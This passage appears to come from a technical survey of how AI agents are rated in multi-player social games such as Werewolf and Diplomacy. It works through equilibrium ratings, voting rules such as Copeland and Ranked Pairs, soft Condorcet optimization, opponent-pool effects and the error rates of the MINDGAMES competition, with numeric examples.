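substitution index for *a* and *b* = average, over all teams that include *a*, of (the team's value − its value with *b* in *a*'s place)

In the formula as printed, a positive number means that the team does better with *a*. According to the accompanying text, a positive number favours bringing in *b*, so either the formula or the text has the wrong sign. The conclusions stated in the text are still clear. Bringing in Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped in every role, whichever model it replaced. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 helped except when they replaced Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and GPT-5 mini and both Grok models were generally weak teammates.

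For Villagers and Werewolves, the index adds information to plain win rates because it compares two models in the same role with the same partners, though it still averages over the opposing side. A Seer or Doctor team has only one member, so for those roles the index is just the difference between two models' win rates. The index also gives every team equal weight, however rarely that team played. If models filled the seats at random, any given model would have held all four Villager seats in only about eight of the 31,472 games.

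### What the equilibrium adds

If one model has the highest win rate in every role, the calculation becomes very simple. Both model players always choose that model, since it is the best choice whatever the role. The role player then scores zero with any role, so the greatest-entropy equilibrium gives all four roles the same weight. Apart from the adjustment for noise, the rating reduces to:

rating = average over the four roles of (the model's win rate − the best model's win rate)

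Game Arena's results seem close to this case. According to the substitution index, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate as Seer and as Doctor, and it also improved Villager and Werewolf teams. Its rating is close to zero, which is what the simple formula would give it. This is an inference from the published formulas, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do not report it. If it is right, a spreadsheet could produce nearly the same leaderboard, and the role player is not selecting the most revealing roles as intended. Liu and colleagues' penalty for choosing the same model guards against this problem, but Game Arena's published formulas do not include it.

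Equal weights also make the ratings depend on how the organiser lists the roles. Suppose a model trails the leader by 2 points as Villager and by 6 points in each of the other three roles. Its rating is −5, but it would rise to −3.7 if the organiser listed the four Villager seats as separate roles, even though no result had changed. Affinity entropy would avoid this by counting the four entries as copies. Deviation ratings would avoid it too, but in this case they would be based on the mix of roles that makes the leader's closest rival look as weak as possible, which is a harsh basis for a leaderboard.

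Weighting roles equally has two advantages, though a plain average of each model's win rates by role would have them too. It avoids the imbalance in the pairwise Elo ratings, where Werewolf games supply half of an agent's comparisons, and it prevents a model from gaining a higher rating by drawing the easier role more often.

### The same order from every method

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared their ratings with Elo, OpenSkill and two voting rules, Copeland and Ranked Pairs. Copeland counts how many other models each model beats, and Ranked Pairs builds a ranking from the head-to-head margins. All the methods put the eight models in the same order. This agreement makes the order more believable, but it also means the choice of method didn't affect the ranking.

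They claim that their method gives tighter intervals than Elo and OpenSkill and separates the top models better. Because the methods use different scales, the table below gives the width of each model's interval as a share of the distance between the highest and lowest ratings.

| Model | Equilibrium rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 9% | 11% |
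| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 24% | 11% |
| Grok 4 | 26% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33% | Fixed at 0 |

The equilibrium intervals are tighter for the top two models and wider for the rest. The interval for first place is probably narrow largely because of the choice of reference point. If the equilibrium nearly always picks Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the method mostly compares that model with itself. Similarly, GPT-5 mini has no interval under Elo because its rating is defined as zero.

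Both methods also separate three of the seven neighbouring pairs in the ranking, meaning that the two models' intervals don't overlap. Only the equilibrium ratings separate Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose Elo intervals overlap slightly, and only Elo separates Grok 4 from GPT-5 mini. The tabulated Elo ratings used here don't support the claim about intervals, though that claim rests on a chart of "group Elo" ratings, which may differ.

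### Is the measure unbiased?

The formulas don't justify Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' description of their method as the "definitive, unbiased measure of model skill." The main problem is that *v* averages over everyone else at the table before the equilibrium calculation begins, so the ratings still depend on which models took part.

Suppose X and Y play as Werewolves against villages made up entirely of P or entirely of Q.

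| | Against P | Against Q | Average with one P and one Q | Average with one P and three copies of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 40% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two extra copies of Q put Y ahead of X as a Werewolf, although neither X nor Y has changed how it plays. The equilibrium can't correct for this because it uses only the averages. Adding a copied row to the finished table of win rates would be harmless if one model led in every role. But a company that enters two similar models is in effect adding a copy to the games, which can change the averages themselves.

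The averaging also rules out cycles within a role. If X has a higher win rate as Seer than Y, and Y has a higher one than Z, then X must have a higher one than Z, even if Z regularly beats X when they play each other. The equilibrium can represent a trade-off between roles, such as one model being the better Seer and another the better Werewolf, but not one agent's tendency to beat a particular opponent. Both limits are inferences from the published formulas.

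The role player's payoff is also statistically biased. It ignores the sign of the difference between models, so chance differences never cancel out. If seats were shared equally, each model played the Seer in about 3,900 games, and two equally good Seers would differ by about 0.9 percentage points on average through luck alone. The payoff would include this as if it were a real gap. The error is larger for roles with fewer games, so it shifts weight towards the roles measured least precisely.

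Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues try to prevent this by adjusting for noise. Before solving for the equilibrium, they treat each win rate *v* as the centre of a bell curve and calculate the probability that a random draw from one model's curve is higher than a draw from the other's. But the standard deviation they give, √(*v* × (1 − *v*)), describes the luck in a single game, not the uncertainty in a win rate over thousands of games. If two models win 55% and 45% of their games as Seer, the formula gives 55.7% whether each has played ten games or 10,000. It therefore shrinks well-measured gaps about as much as poorly measured ones. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of games would fix this and put the probability at almost 100% for models with 3,900 games each.

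## Rankings from voting rules

Copeland and Ranked Pairs, the two rules that put Game Arena's Werewolf models in the same order as its leaderboard, come from the theory of elections. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot and colleagues propose ranking agents with such rules. Each game counts as a ballot that lists the players in the order they finished, and a voting rule combines the ballots into one ranking. In Diplomacy, for example, a ballot can list the seven players by how many supply centres they held at the end.

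Ranking by a voting rule suits free-for-all games because it needs only the finishing order. The organiser doesn't have to choose an equilibrium or fill a table with results for every possible seating. Ranking ten agents takes only 45 head-to-head counts, however many play in each game.

### Twelve ballots that contain a circle

Suppose A, B and C play 12 three-player games, which end as follows.

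| Number of games | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A finishes ahead of B in 8 games and behind in 4, a margin of 4. B finishes ahead of C in 9 games and behind in 3, a margin of 6. C finishes ahead of A in 7 games and behind in 5, a margin of 2.

Copeland's rule gives an agent one point for each rival it leads head to head and half a point for each tie. Every agent here leads one rival, so all three score 1.

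Ranked Pairs goes through the head-to-head results from largest margin to smallest, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle. Here it accepts B over C, then A over B. C over A would complete a cycle, so it skips that result and returns the order A, B, C.

Maximal lotteries assigns each agent a probability. As in Nash averaging, two managers each pick an agent, but the payoff is the margin between the two agents. The rule returns the equilibrium probabilities of this game. In a circle of three, each agent's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 6/12, B gets 2/12 and C gets 4/12. No single pick does better than even against this mix. A manager who always picks A gains 4 when the opponent picks B and loses 2 when the opponent picks C, but the opponent picks C twice as often, so the manager breaks even on average.

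| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranked Pairs | First | Second | Third |
| Maximal lotteries | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Elo (Bradley–Terry fit) | 58 | 58 | 0 |

The four methods produce four different rankings, and the ballots alone are not enough to determine which is right. Maximal lotteries ranks C above B, even though B usually finishes ahead of C.

Lanctot and colleagues get a full ranking from maximal lotteries by removing every agent that has a positive probability and repeating the calculation on the rest, which sorts the pool into levels. A level with several agents usually indicates a circle or a tie. They found a circle among three language models in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question. But two of the three results that formed the circle had a margin of only 2 votes, in a dataset of 33,000 conversations. If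 either had gone the other way, the circle would have disappeared, so maximal lotteries can be as sensitive to small errors as Nash averaging.

### When Elo and the majority disagree

Elo and the voting rules can disagree even without a cycle. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five ballots, two in the order A, B, C and three in the order C, A, B.

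C finishes ahead of A in three of five games, and ahead of B in three of five. An agent that leads every rival head to head is called a Condorcet winner. Copeland, Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries all put such an agent first if one exists.

Elo ranks A first. A finishes ahead of B in all five games and ahead of C in two, so it wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, while C wins 6. A Bradley–Terry fit rates A about 53 points above C and predicts that A will finish ahead of C 58% of the time, although A did so in only 40% of the games.

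Which agent is better depends on what the organiser wants to know. C usually finishes ahead of any given rival, and here it also wins the most games. A finishes ahead of the most rivals on average, because it never comes last. In Diplomacy, someone who cares only about outright wins should prefer C, but A is better for average placing.

### Soft Condorcet optimization

The Kemeny–Young rule combines ballots by choosing the ranking that contradicts them least. For each possible ranking, it counts the pairs of agents that each ballot puts in the opposite order, then adds up the counts. In the 12-game example, the order A, B, C contradicts 14 of the 36 comparisons, fewer than any other order. The rule's drawback is that the number of possible orders grows very quickly, from 6 for three agents to about 21 trillion for 16.

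Soft Condorcet optimization approximates this rule by giving each agent a rating, usually between 0 and 100. Every pair on every ballot adds a penalty:

penalty = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((rating of the agent that finished ahead − rating of the other agent) ÷ τ))

The constant τ controls how sharply the penalty changes with the rating gap. If τ is 1, two equally rated agents add 0.5 to the total. If the agent that finished ahead has a rating 5 points higher, the pair adds only 0.007, and if its rating is 5 points lower, the pair adds 0.993. The total is therefore close to a count of contradicted pairs, but it changes smoothly, so a computer can reduce it in small steps. All the ratings start at the same value. The computer then repeatedly draws a few ballots at random and moves the ratings in the direction that lowers the penalties on those ballots.

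A ballot doesn't have to include every agent. A seven-player game in a pool of thousands adds 21 penalties and changes only those seven players' ratings. Agents that have never met can still be compared through shared opponents, as in a Bradley–Terry fit.

The soft Condorcet formula uses the same curve as Elo for a different purpose. Elo uses the curve to predict results and fits the ratings that make the observed results most probable, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Its penalty for an upset is −ln(predicted chance of the result), which is 2.3 if the loser was a 90% favourite and 4.6 if it was a 99% favourite. The soft Condorcet penalties for the same upsets are 0.90 and 0.99. Because no single upset can add more than 1 to the total penalty, the ratings with the lowest total can be badly wrong about a minority of games if they put the majority in the right order.

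The ratings are a poor measure of how much better one agent is than another. If two agents play only each other and one wins 51 of 100 games, rating them 100 and 0 gives the lowest total penalty. Lanctot and colleagues say the ratings serve only to order the agents.

A Condorcet winner provably gets the highest allowed rating in any solution with the lowest possible penalty, though other agents may share that rating. The search can stop before it finds such a solution. On real election and sports data with up to 500 candidates, the method ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of candidates. With more than 500 candidates, it did so in 56% of cases.

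A second version of the method adjusts each agent's rating by the number of places between its predicted and actual finish. This version has no false solutions where the search could get stuck, but it doesn't guarantee that a Condorcet winner ranks first. In the five-ballot example, it ranks A first, as Elo does.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) combines soft Condorcet optimization with alpha-rank. Alpha-rank orders the candidate programs within each game, and soft Condorcet optimization then treats each game's order as a ballot. The alpha-rank scores therefore don't need to be comparable between games.

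### Tests on simulated games and Diplomacy records

Lanctot and colleagues first tested the method on simulated tournaments, where they knew the agents' true order. Twenty agents with different skills played four-player games, and each agent's performance was its skill plus some luck. The researchers ran 200 tournaments of each size, from 5 to 200 games. In one version they drew players at random, and in the other they matched players of similar skill.

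When at least 59% of the pairs of players had never met, soft Condorcet optimization came closest to the true order in both versions of the simulation. With more data, Elo did about as well when players met at random, and Ranked Pairs did about as well when the organiser matched players by skill. The simulated games involved little luck, with a standard deviation of 5 for luck and 30 for skill, and had no circles, teams or alliances.

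The Diplomacy test used the 31,049 webDiplomacy games mentioned earlier, which people played between 2008 and 2019. The average person played about four games, and fewer than one in 2,000 pairs of players ever played in the same game. The researchers split the games at random 50 times, each time producing a ranking from 28,049 games and using it to predict the finishing order in the other 3,000. Everyone in the test games had also played in at least one of the games used for the ranking.

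Each game has 21 pairs of players, so guessing would get 10.5 of them wrong on average.

| Method | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 21 | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet, second version | 8.05 | 38.3% |
| Soft Condorcet, main version | 8.10 | 38.6% |
| Elo | 8.34 | 39.7% |
| Copeland | 8.34 | 39.7% |
| Plurality (number of first places) | 8.57 | 40.8% |

The best method got about one more pair right than Elo in every three or four games, a real but small improvement. The table probably slightly overstates the accuracy of soft Condorcet optimization. Its error on the test games fell and then rose as the calculation continued, and the figures come from the lowest point, but someone predicting future games wouldn't know when to stop. In their 2023 study of the same records, Lanctot and colleagues found that Copeland beat Elo significantly, but here the two are level.

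Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries aren't in the table because they would take too much computing with 52,958 players. Both would be easy to run on ten language models. A tournament that small would also have far more games per pair, so the main advantage of soft Condorcet optimization might not matter much.

The method can also update ratings after each game, which is necessary in a live arena. In the longer version of their paper, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024) updated ratings this way in a single pass through the Diplomacy games. The method predicted the test games significantly better than Elo when the updates were large, and about as well when they were small.

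### Copies, newcomers and conflicting requirements

Adding copies of an agent can distort Elo's predictions even when the results contain no cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit gives A about a 78% chance against C when the pool has one B, but Lanctot and colleagues report that Elo predicts 63% when it has ten copies of B.

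Adding a copy of one agent can change how the other agents rank under some voting rules but not others. Suppose a copy of C joins the 12 games above and always finishes next to C, just ahead in half the games and just behind in the rest. Under Copeland, B now leads both C and its copy and scores 2, C and its copy score 1.5 each, and A, which had tied for first, comes last with 1. Ranked Pairs still puts A first and B second. Maximal lotteries still gives A 50% and B 17%, and C and its copy share C's original 33%.

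The formal guarantee covers only copies that finish next to each other on every ballot. Two copies of a language model wouldn't always finish next to each other in Diplomacy, because one can win a game in which the other is eliminated. Adding a copy would also change the games, because it would take another agent's seat.

Lanctot and colleagues claim that voting can also be more robust than Nash averaging when different agents join. Their evidence is the Atari comparison, in which adding a human and an agent that pressed buttons at random greatly changed the Nash averaging results, while the voting rules kept the original eight programs in almost the same order. But the rules disagreed widely about the human, who came first under plurality and seventh out of ten under Copeland.

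Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule that always names a definite winner can satisfy two reasonable requirements at once. One is that a Condorcet winner comes first. The other is that an agent that wins both halves of a season also wins the whole season.

| Rule | Condorcet winner comes first | Resists copies | Winning both halves means winning overall |
|---|---|---|---|
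| Plurality | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maximal lotteries avoids the conflict by giving each agent a probability, which is partly why Lanctot and colleagues recommend it. If the agents beat each other in a circle, an organiser who needs a single winner still has to decide how to pick one from the probabilities.

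### What a finishing order leaves out

A ballot records who finished ahead but not by how much. In the earlier example with honest and lying negotiators, two honest negotiators earn twice as much as two liars, but both pairs produce a tied ballot. When a liar meets an honest negotiator, the ballot ranks the liar first, even though the two earn less in total than two honest negotiators would. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring scores may discard useful information.

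An organiser can recover some of it by changing what the ballots rank. In the MIT-led negotiation competition, for example, one ballot could rank all the agents by their average earnings in the chair scenario, another by their earnings in the job scenario, and others by the value they created. The chair's small dollar amounts would no longer matter, because a voting rule never compares scores between ballots. The organiser would still have to decide how many ballots to give each measure.

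Werewolf ballots contain even less information, because teammates always tie. Lanctot and colleagues broke ties at random in their own tests. In eight-player Werewolf, that would add 16 random orderings to each ballot's 12 real comparisons, so it would be better to leave the tied pairs out.

Unlike the Elo formulas for Werewolf and Diplomacy, these voting rules also have no term for side advantage, so the organiser has to balance the seats before the games begin.

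The number of games matters too. Plurality favours agents that play often, because they have more chances to finish first. Ranked Pairs has a subtler bias when it uses raw vote margins, because agents that meet more often can have larger margins between them. It accepts a 600–400 record (a margin of 200) before a 90–10 record (a margin of 80), although the second is far more one-sided.

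## How opponents and teammates change an agent's rating

An agent's rating can change even if its play stays the same, because the pool affects the rating in several ways.

A rating depends on which opponents an agent meets and how often. Suppose every opponent has an Elo rating of zero, and an agent wins half its games against each of them except one, which it has learned to beat 90% of the time. If a tenth of its games are against that opponent, it wins 54% overall and gets a rating of 28. If half its games are against that opponent, it wins 70% overall and gets a rating of 147. Adding copies of that opponent to the pool has the same effect.

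Teammates also affect an agent's rating. *MINDGAMES* describes mafia agents whose private reasoning leaked into their public messages and revealed who their partners were. The partner may then lose a game that it played well.

Player pools also have conventions, habits that work only because the other players share them. In no-press Diplomacy, for example, players use some orders as signals, and an agent that doesn't know what they mean will misread its neighbours.

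Players may recognise an agent and treat it differently. In Diplomacy, people who know that Austria is a program might refuse to ally with it or try to trick it, however well it plays.

### One agent against six copies of another

To see how conventions affect Diplomacy scores, researchers run games with one copy of agent A and six of agent B, then games with one copy of B and six of A. They compare the lone agent's average score with an equal share, 14.3%. If A scores above 14.3% against six Bs and B scores below it against six As, A is the stronger agent in both settings. But both lone agents can score below 14.3%, and then neither is stronger in both settings.

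The clearest example comes from 2021, before language models played Diplomacy. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* reports results for DORA, the self-play agent that later entered the Diplodocus tournament, against agents trained on records of human games. A single human-data agent lost by a wide margin when it played against six DORAs, but a single DORA did no better than average against human-data agents.

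A single rating for each agent can't explain both results. Under the seven-player Elo formula used for Diplodocus, an agent that averages 14.3% against six identical opponents must have the same rating as they do, so one of those opponents should also average 14.3% against six copies of the agent. If a lone human-data agent averaged only 2% against six copies of DORA, say, the formula would rate DORA about 365 points higher and predict that a lone DORA would average 58% against six human-data agents.

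*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* concludes that the agent DORA had converged to an equilibrium very different from human play, and that many such equilibria may exist. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but with seven players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player using it against every opponent.

Other agents from that period show that self-play doesn't always have this drawback. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a 2019 self-play agent that did well among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated humans. A 2020 agent was trained with a method that limited its drift from human conventions. It beat pure imitation agents both when one copy of it played against six of them and when six copies played against one. Diplodocus also stayed close to human habits, and both of its versions finished far above DORA in the tournament with people.

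Testing each agent against six copies of every other agent takes many games. Ten agents make 90 combinations of a lone agent and a majority, or 630 if the lone agent plays all seven powers. Even then, the results are weak evidence of how an agent would do against a mix of agents, because six copies of one agent always share the same conventions.

### Cicero's anonymous league games

Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a planning program so it could play the full game of Diplomacy, including private messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league against 82 different people and averaged 25.8% of the points. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

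The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so if Cicero averages 25.8%, the other six players must average 12.4%. The developers' point that Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average therefore adds no new evidence.

Cicero's score is well above an equal share, but 40 games leave a wide margin of error. If its results varied as much as Diplodocus's, its standard error was about 4.5 percentage points, so its true average against this league was probably between 17% and 35%.

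Cicero played anonymously, so people had no announced reason to treat it differently from other players, and no message during the games suggested that anyone thought it was a program. In the Diplodocus tournament, by contrast, people could have tried to guess which player was the program. Cicero's opponents still may not have been representative. They were people who had joined this league, and they played with five-minute negotiation turns. Stronger players or slower games might have produced a different score.

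### Language models against one fixed opponent

Newer Diplomacy studies, such as *DipLLM*, often test language models against a single type of opponent. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the opponent for several large models and for COS-PLAY, a small agent they had trained to build a library of reusable skills. They scored each agent by the average number of supply centres it held.

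| Agent | Average centres, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, playing itself | 4.70 ± 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.16 ± 0.19 |
| COS-PLAY | 2.96 ± 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.72 ± 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, the model COS-PLAY was built on | 2.64 ± 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.46 ± 0.25 |

GPT-5.4 ranks first largely because it was the fixed opponent, so it played among six copies of itself. The board has 34 centres, so seven copies of any model average 34/7 = 4.86 each once they have taken them all. Gemini would probably have scored close to that if it had been the fixed opponent. GPT-5.4's score of 4.70 is still a useful baseline for one player among six copies of GPT-5.4, and every other model scored well below it. But DORA's results show why the reverse test is needed too, since a lone GPT-5.4 might also struggle among six copies of Gemini.

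The opponent may also have been too strong for the results to show differences between the other agents. The seven powers start with 22 centres, an average of 3.14 each, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished above that average. Wu and colleagues say COS-PLAY did 8.8% better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference is only 0.24 centres and could easily be chance.

COS-PLAY may have had another advantage, because its training began with games generated by GPT-5.4. If it learned to play somewhat like GPT-5.4, it might do better in games with copies of GPT-5.4 than in games with other models. Tests against a second fixed opponent from another company would help check this.

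### Errors in the MINDGAMES competition

A few unreliable players can distort the ratings of everyone they meet. *MINDGAMES* describes a NeurIPS 2025 competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents that played 29,571 games. Teams first revised their agents on an open ladder that ran from July to October. The organisers then reset the ratings for a final stage, which had an Efficient division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and an Unlimited division for any model.

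Many games in the final stage contained an invalid action, such as an illegal clue or a vote in the wrong format.

| Game | Games in the final stage | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto, the game of dividing troops | 1,491 | 8.5% |
| Codenames, a word-association game for two pairs | 879 | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% |

The prisoner's dilemma has no recorded errors partly because the software replaces an invalid choice with "cooperate". In Secret Mafia, the software silently corrects invalid actions by the Doctor or Detective, but it eliminates a player who makes two invalid votes in a row.

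A single elimination of this kind can decide a game. If the two mafia kill one of their four opponents on the first night, and one of the remaining three is then eliminated for making two invalid votes, the sides are equal in number and the mafia win before the village has voted anyone out. This fits the finding that games cut short by errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12.

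The figures for the top five teams in the Efficient division show how common errors were.

| Team | Games | Win rate | Games in which its agent made an error | Games ended by its own error | Games ended by another player's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 73.1% | 4 | 4 | 61 |
| Tungsten | 132 | 64.4% | 10 | 5 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 106 | 46.2% | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Phoebus | 122 | 48.4% | 11 | 11 | 58 |
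| Order of the Phoenix | 132 | 13.6% | 111 | 43 | 53 |

Each of these agents played only one game in which nobody made an error. The agent from Order of the Phoenix probably caused much of the problem, since it made an error in 111 of its 132 games. The division's seven ranked agents have 798 game entries between them, enough for only about 130 to 150 six-player games, so much the same group played every time.

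*MINDGAMES* concludes that the Secret Mafia rankings mainly reflect survival in games where other agents failed, but it doesn't calculate how much the errors changed the ratings. The published totals can't show whether RLGaming was an average player or a dominant one in games that were played to the end. RLGaming won 95 of its 130 games, and another player's error ended 61 of the 130. It won 49% of the rest if it won all 61 of those games, and about 93% if it won half of them.

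Errors don't seem to explain the whole ranking. Other players' errors ended a similar share of each of the five teams' games, between 40% and 48%. Order of the Phoenix's own errors help explain why it came fifth, but Odyssean's agent made none and still finished behind two agents that did. Those two may have played better, or more often been on the side that benefited from other players' errors.

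As a rule of thumb, *MINDGAMES* suggests not treating a ranking as a measure of strategy if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the median failed game ends less than halfway through its normal length. These thresholds seem reasonable, but they come from only four different games.

### When the measures disagree

*MINDGAMES* also compares each agent's TrueSkill score with its total reward, which in Secret Mafia rises by 1 for a win and falls by 1 for a loss. It reports that Efficient agents had positive TrueSkill scores and total rewards near zero, while Unlimited agents had higher rewards but lower TrueSkill scores. The top agents' published win rates don't fit this description well. RLGaming won 95 games and lost 35 in the Efficient division, for a total of +60. Phoebus, which came first in the Unlimited division, won 43 of 52 games, for a total of +34.

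In the Unlimited division, an agent from the team Awu won 77.4% of its games but had a TrueSkill score of −0.1, while one from CerebrAI won 66.0% and had a score of 4.7. Different opponents and roles could explain why the agent that won more often was rated lower. It could also be chance, since each agent played only about 50 games and each score has an uncertainty of 2.8.

The top three Unlimited teams in Secret Mafia finished with scores of 13.9, 7.8 and 3.2, well below the starting mean of 25. *MINDGAMES* doesn't explain why. A penalty for uncertainty seems unlikely to be the reason, because *MINDGAMES* treats scores from the same set of tables as plain means when it builds its reference pool.

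The best explanation is probably that ratings drift down when TrueSkill adds up the ratings of unequal teams. In the Efficient division, the average final score was between 24 and 26 in each of the three games without unequal teams, but only 14 in Secret Mafia. The Unlimited division also included baseline agents whose ratings were fixed at their open-ladder levels. If those ratings had already drifted down, they would also have kept the scores of agents that played against the baselines low.

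Once the drift is complete, an average agent should have a score near zero, or below zero if the mafia win more often than the village. One Unlimited agent won 50.6% of its 538 games and had a score of −3.7, which is consistent with this. This is an inference, because it isn't clear how the software rates the two teams. In any case, RLGaming's score of 27.2 in the Efficient division is not evidence that its agent was better than Phoebus's, which scored 13.9 in the Unlimited division.

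### Negotiation competitions

The mix of opponents also affects an agent's rating in bargaining, even when only two agents negotiate at a time. Suppose ten agents, each either hard or flexible, all negotiate once with one another. When two flexible agents meet, they get 70 points each, and when two hard agents meet, they get 30 each. When a hard agent meets a flexible one, the hard agent gets 90 and the flexible one gets 50.

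| Hard agents among the ten | Average for a hard agent | Average for a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 68 |
| 5 | 63 | 59 |
| 9 | 37 | 50 |

Hard agents come first when they are rare and last when they are common, although neither type ever changes its play.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) is an annual contest in which programs bargain over several issues without knowing each other's preferences. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analysed the 2011 contest, which 18 teams entered, and found that the most adaptive strategies were robust across different opponents but didn't necessarily win. A strategy can win a particular tournament because it suits the other entrants.

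The deviation analysis tested whether an agent would gain by switching strategy while the rest of the field stayed the same. In the example above, with one hard agent in the field, a flexible agent that turns hard raises its average from 68 to 83. Flexible agents continue to gain by switching until there are five of each type. A flexible agent would then drop from 59 to 57 by switching, so it stays flexible even though hard agents still score more. A hard agent would also lose by switching, so this mix is an equilibrium.

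Baarslag and colleagues also looked at the size of each equilibrium's basin of attraction, meaning how many starting mixes lead to it. A strategy that survives from many starting mixes depends less on which agents happened to enter. But the analysis covers only submitted strategies, so a new entrant could change the result. It also uses each agent's own score, so a stable mix might still leave everyone worse off than another mix would. In the example, ten flexible agents would each average 70.

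### Ways to control the pool

Organisers can control some of these effects, but each method leaves others in place and most become less useful with time.

| Method | What it holds constant | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced round-robin | How often each agent meets the others | Agents join and leave |
| Frozen reference pool | The opponents and their ratings | New agents outgrow it or train against it |
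| Fixed anchor agent | One point on the rating scale | Its provider changes or withdraws it |
| Unseen partners | The agent's lack of experience with its partners | Developers learn about the partners |
| Anonymous play | What others have been told about the agent | Players learn to recognise its style |

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compared ten language models across 22 games in a balanced round-robin. In two-player games, every pair of models met equally often. In hidden-role games, one model played all the members of a team, and both models in a pair played each side equally often. In free-for-all games, a different model played each seat.

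Giving a whole team to one model removes the luck of which teammates it gets, but the copies may share conventions that other teammates would not. Game Arena's random teams test a model with a wider range of partners, but need far more games to average out the luck. In the study by He and colleagues, each model played each hidden-role game 54 times, 27 per side, so its win rate on one side has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

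A full round-robin also uses many games on one-sided matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plan to save games by scheduling more matches with uncertain outcomes. This makes sense if a single rating per agent predicts every matchup correctly. If it doesn't, the changed mix of opponents can change the ratings, so an organiser should weight the results to count opponents equally, or at least check that doing so doesn't change the ranking.

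*MINDGAMES* offers MG-Ref, a frozen pool of agents. A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule, 96 of them Secret Mafia, against three or four of the best Efficient agents that also made few errors. Only the new agent's rating changes, so developers can test their agents separately and compare the results without waiting for a live tournament.

The Secret Mafia part has only four reference agents, so one of them appears twice in every six-player game. *MINDGAMES* says that stable ratings would probably need more than 15 active agents, and describes a newcomer's score as a local estimate against this pool. Three of the four reference agents were built on the same language model, Qwen3-8B. A newcomer built on that model might play similarly to them and score higher than it would against a different pool.

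All the reference agents come from the division for small models, so a much larger model might beat them nearly every time. Two such models would get similar scores even if one was clearly stronger. Because the pool never changes, developers can also train against it. On the competition's open ladder, some agents had already raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baselines that were always available. Freezing a reference agent's rating keeps its losses from distorting the scale, but a new agent can still learn its weaknesses.

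A fixed anchor agent takes fewer resources than a whole pool and can link one season's ratings to the next. But any error in the anchor's rating for the new season carries over to the agents that play it. This risk is greater when the anchor runs on a company's server, because the company may change the underlying model. Wu and colleagues warn that their own results may change with the model version.

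Chess has a better anchor in the Stockfish engine, which anyone can keep running unchanged. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played their language models against several Stockfish levels to estimate the models' strength on an outside rating scale. They caution that the estimates are less reliable outside the range those levels cover. Werewolf and Diplomacy with messages have no comparable standard opponent. Even a stable anchor becomes less useful as agents improve, which is a problem for older benchmarks, listed by He and colleagues, that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the opponent.

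Tests with unseen partners are the most direct check on conventions. Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* (2021) places trained agents among others they had not trained with, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority, much like the two Diplomacy tests. An organiser could do this for language models by keeping some partners private until the submission deadline, then publishing them with the results so others can check the scores. The next season would need new partners, and the organiser could replay some games with the old ones to see whether the new set was easier.

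## Whether one number can describe skill at these games

People use a single rating to rank agents, predict the results of new games, or measure general skill, and each of these uses needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The number orders agents within one game and pool | Rate the agents on two random halves of the games and compare the orders |
| It predicts new games | Fit the ratings on some games, predict the others, and compare the errors with those of a forecast that knows only the players' roles |
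| It measures a general social skill | Check that the order holds against new opponents and in games that played no part in the rating |

The role-only forecast matters because roles can predict almost as well as ratings. In Game Arena's Werewolf pool, half of the 28 pairs of models are no more than 55 Elo points apart, which gives the higher-rated model in those pairs at most a 58% chance of winning. In the self-play experiment under the same rules, always predicting a village win would have been right 57% of the time.

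No published tournament of language models in these games seems to include that comparison. The closest tests compared rating methods with each other on webDiplomacy records and on Halite.

### Ten models and 22 games

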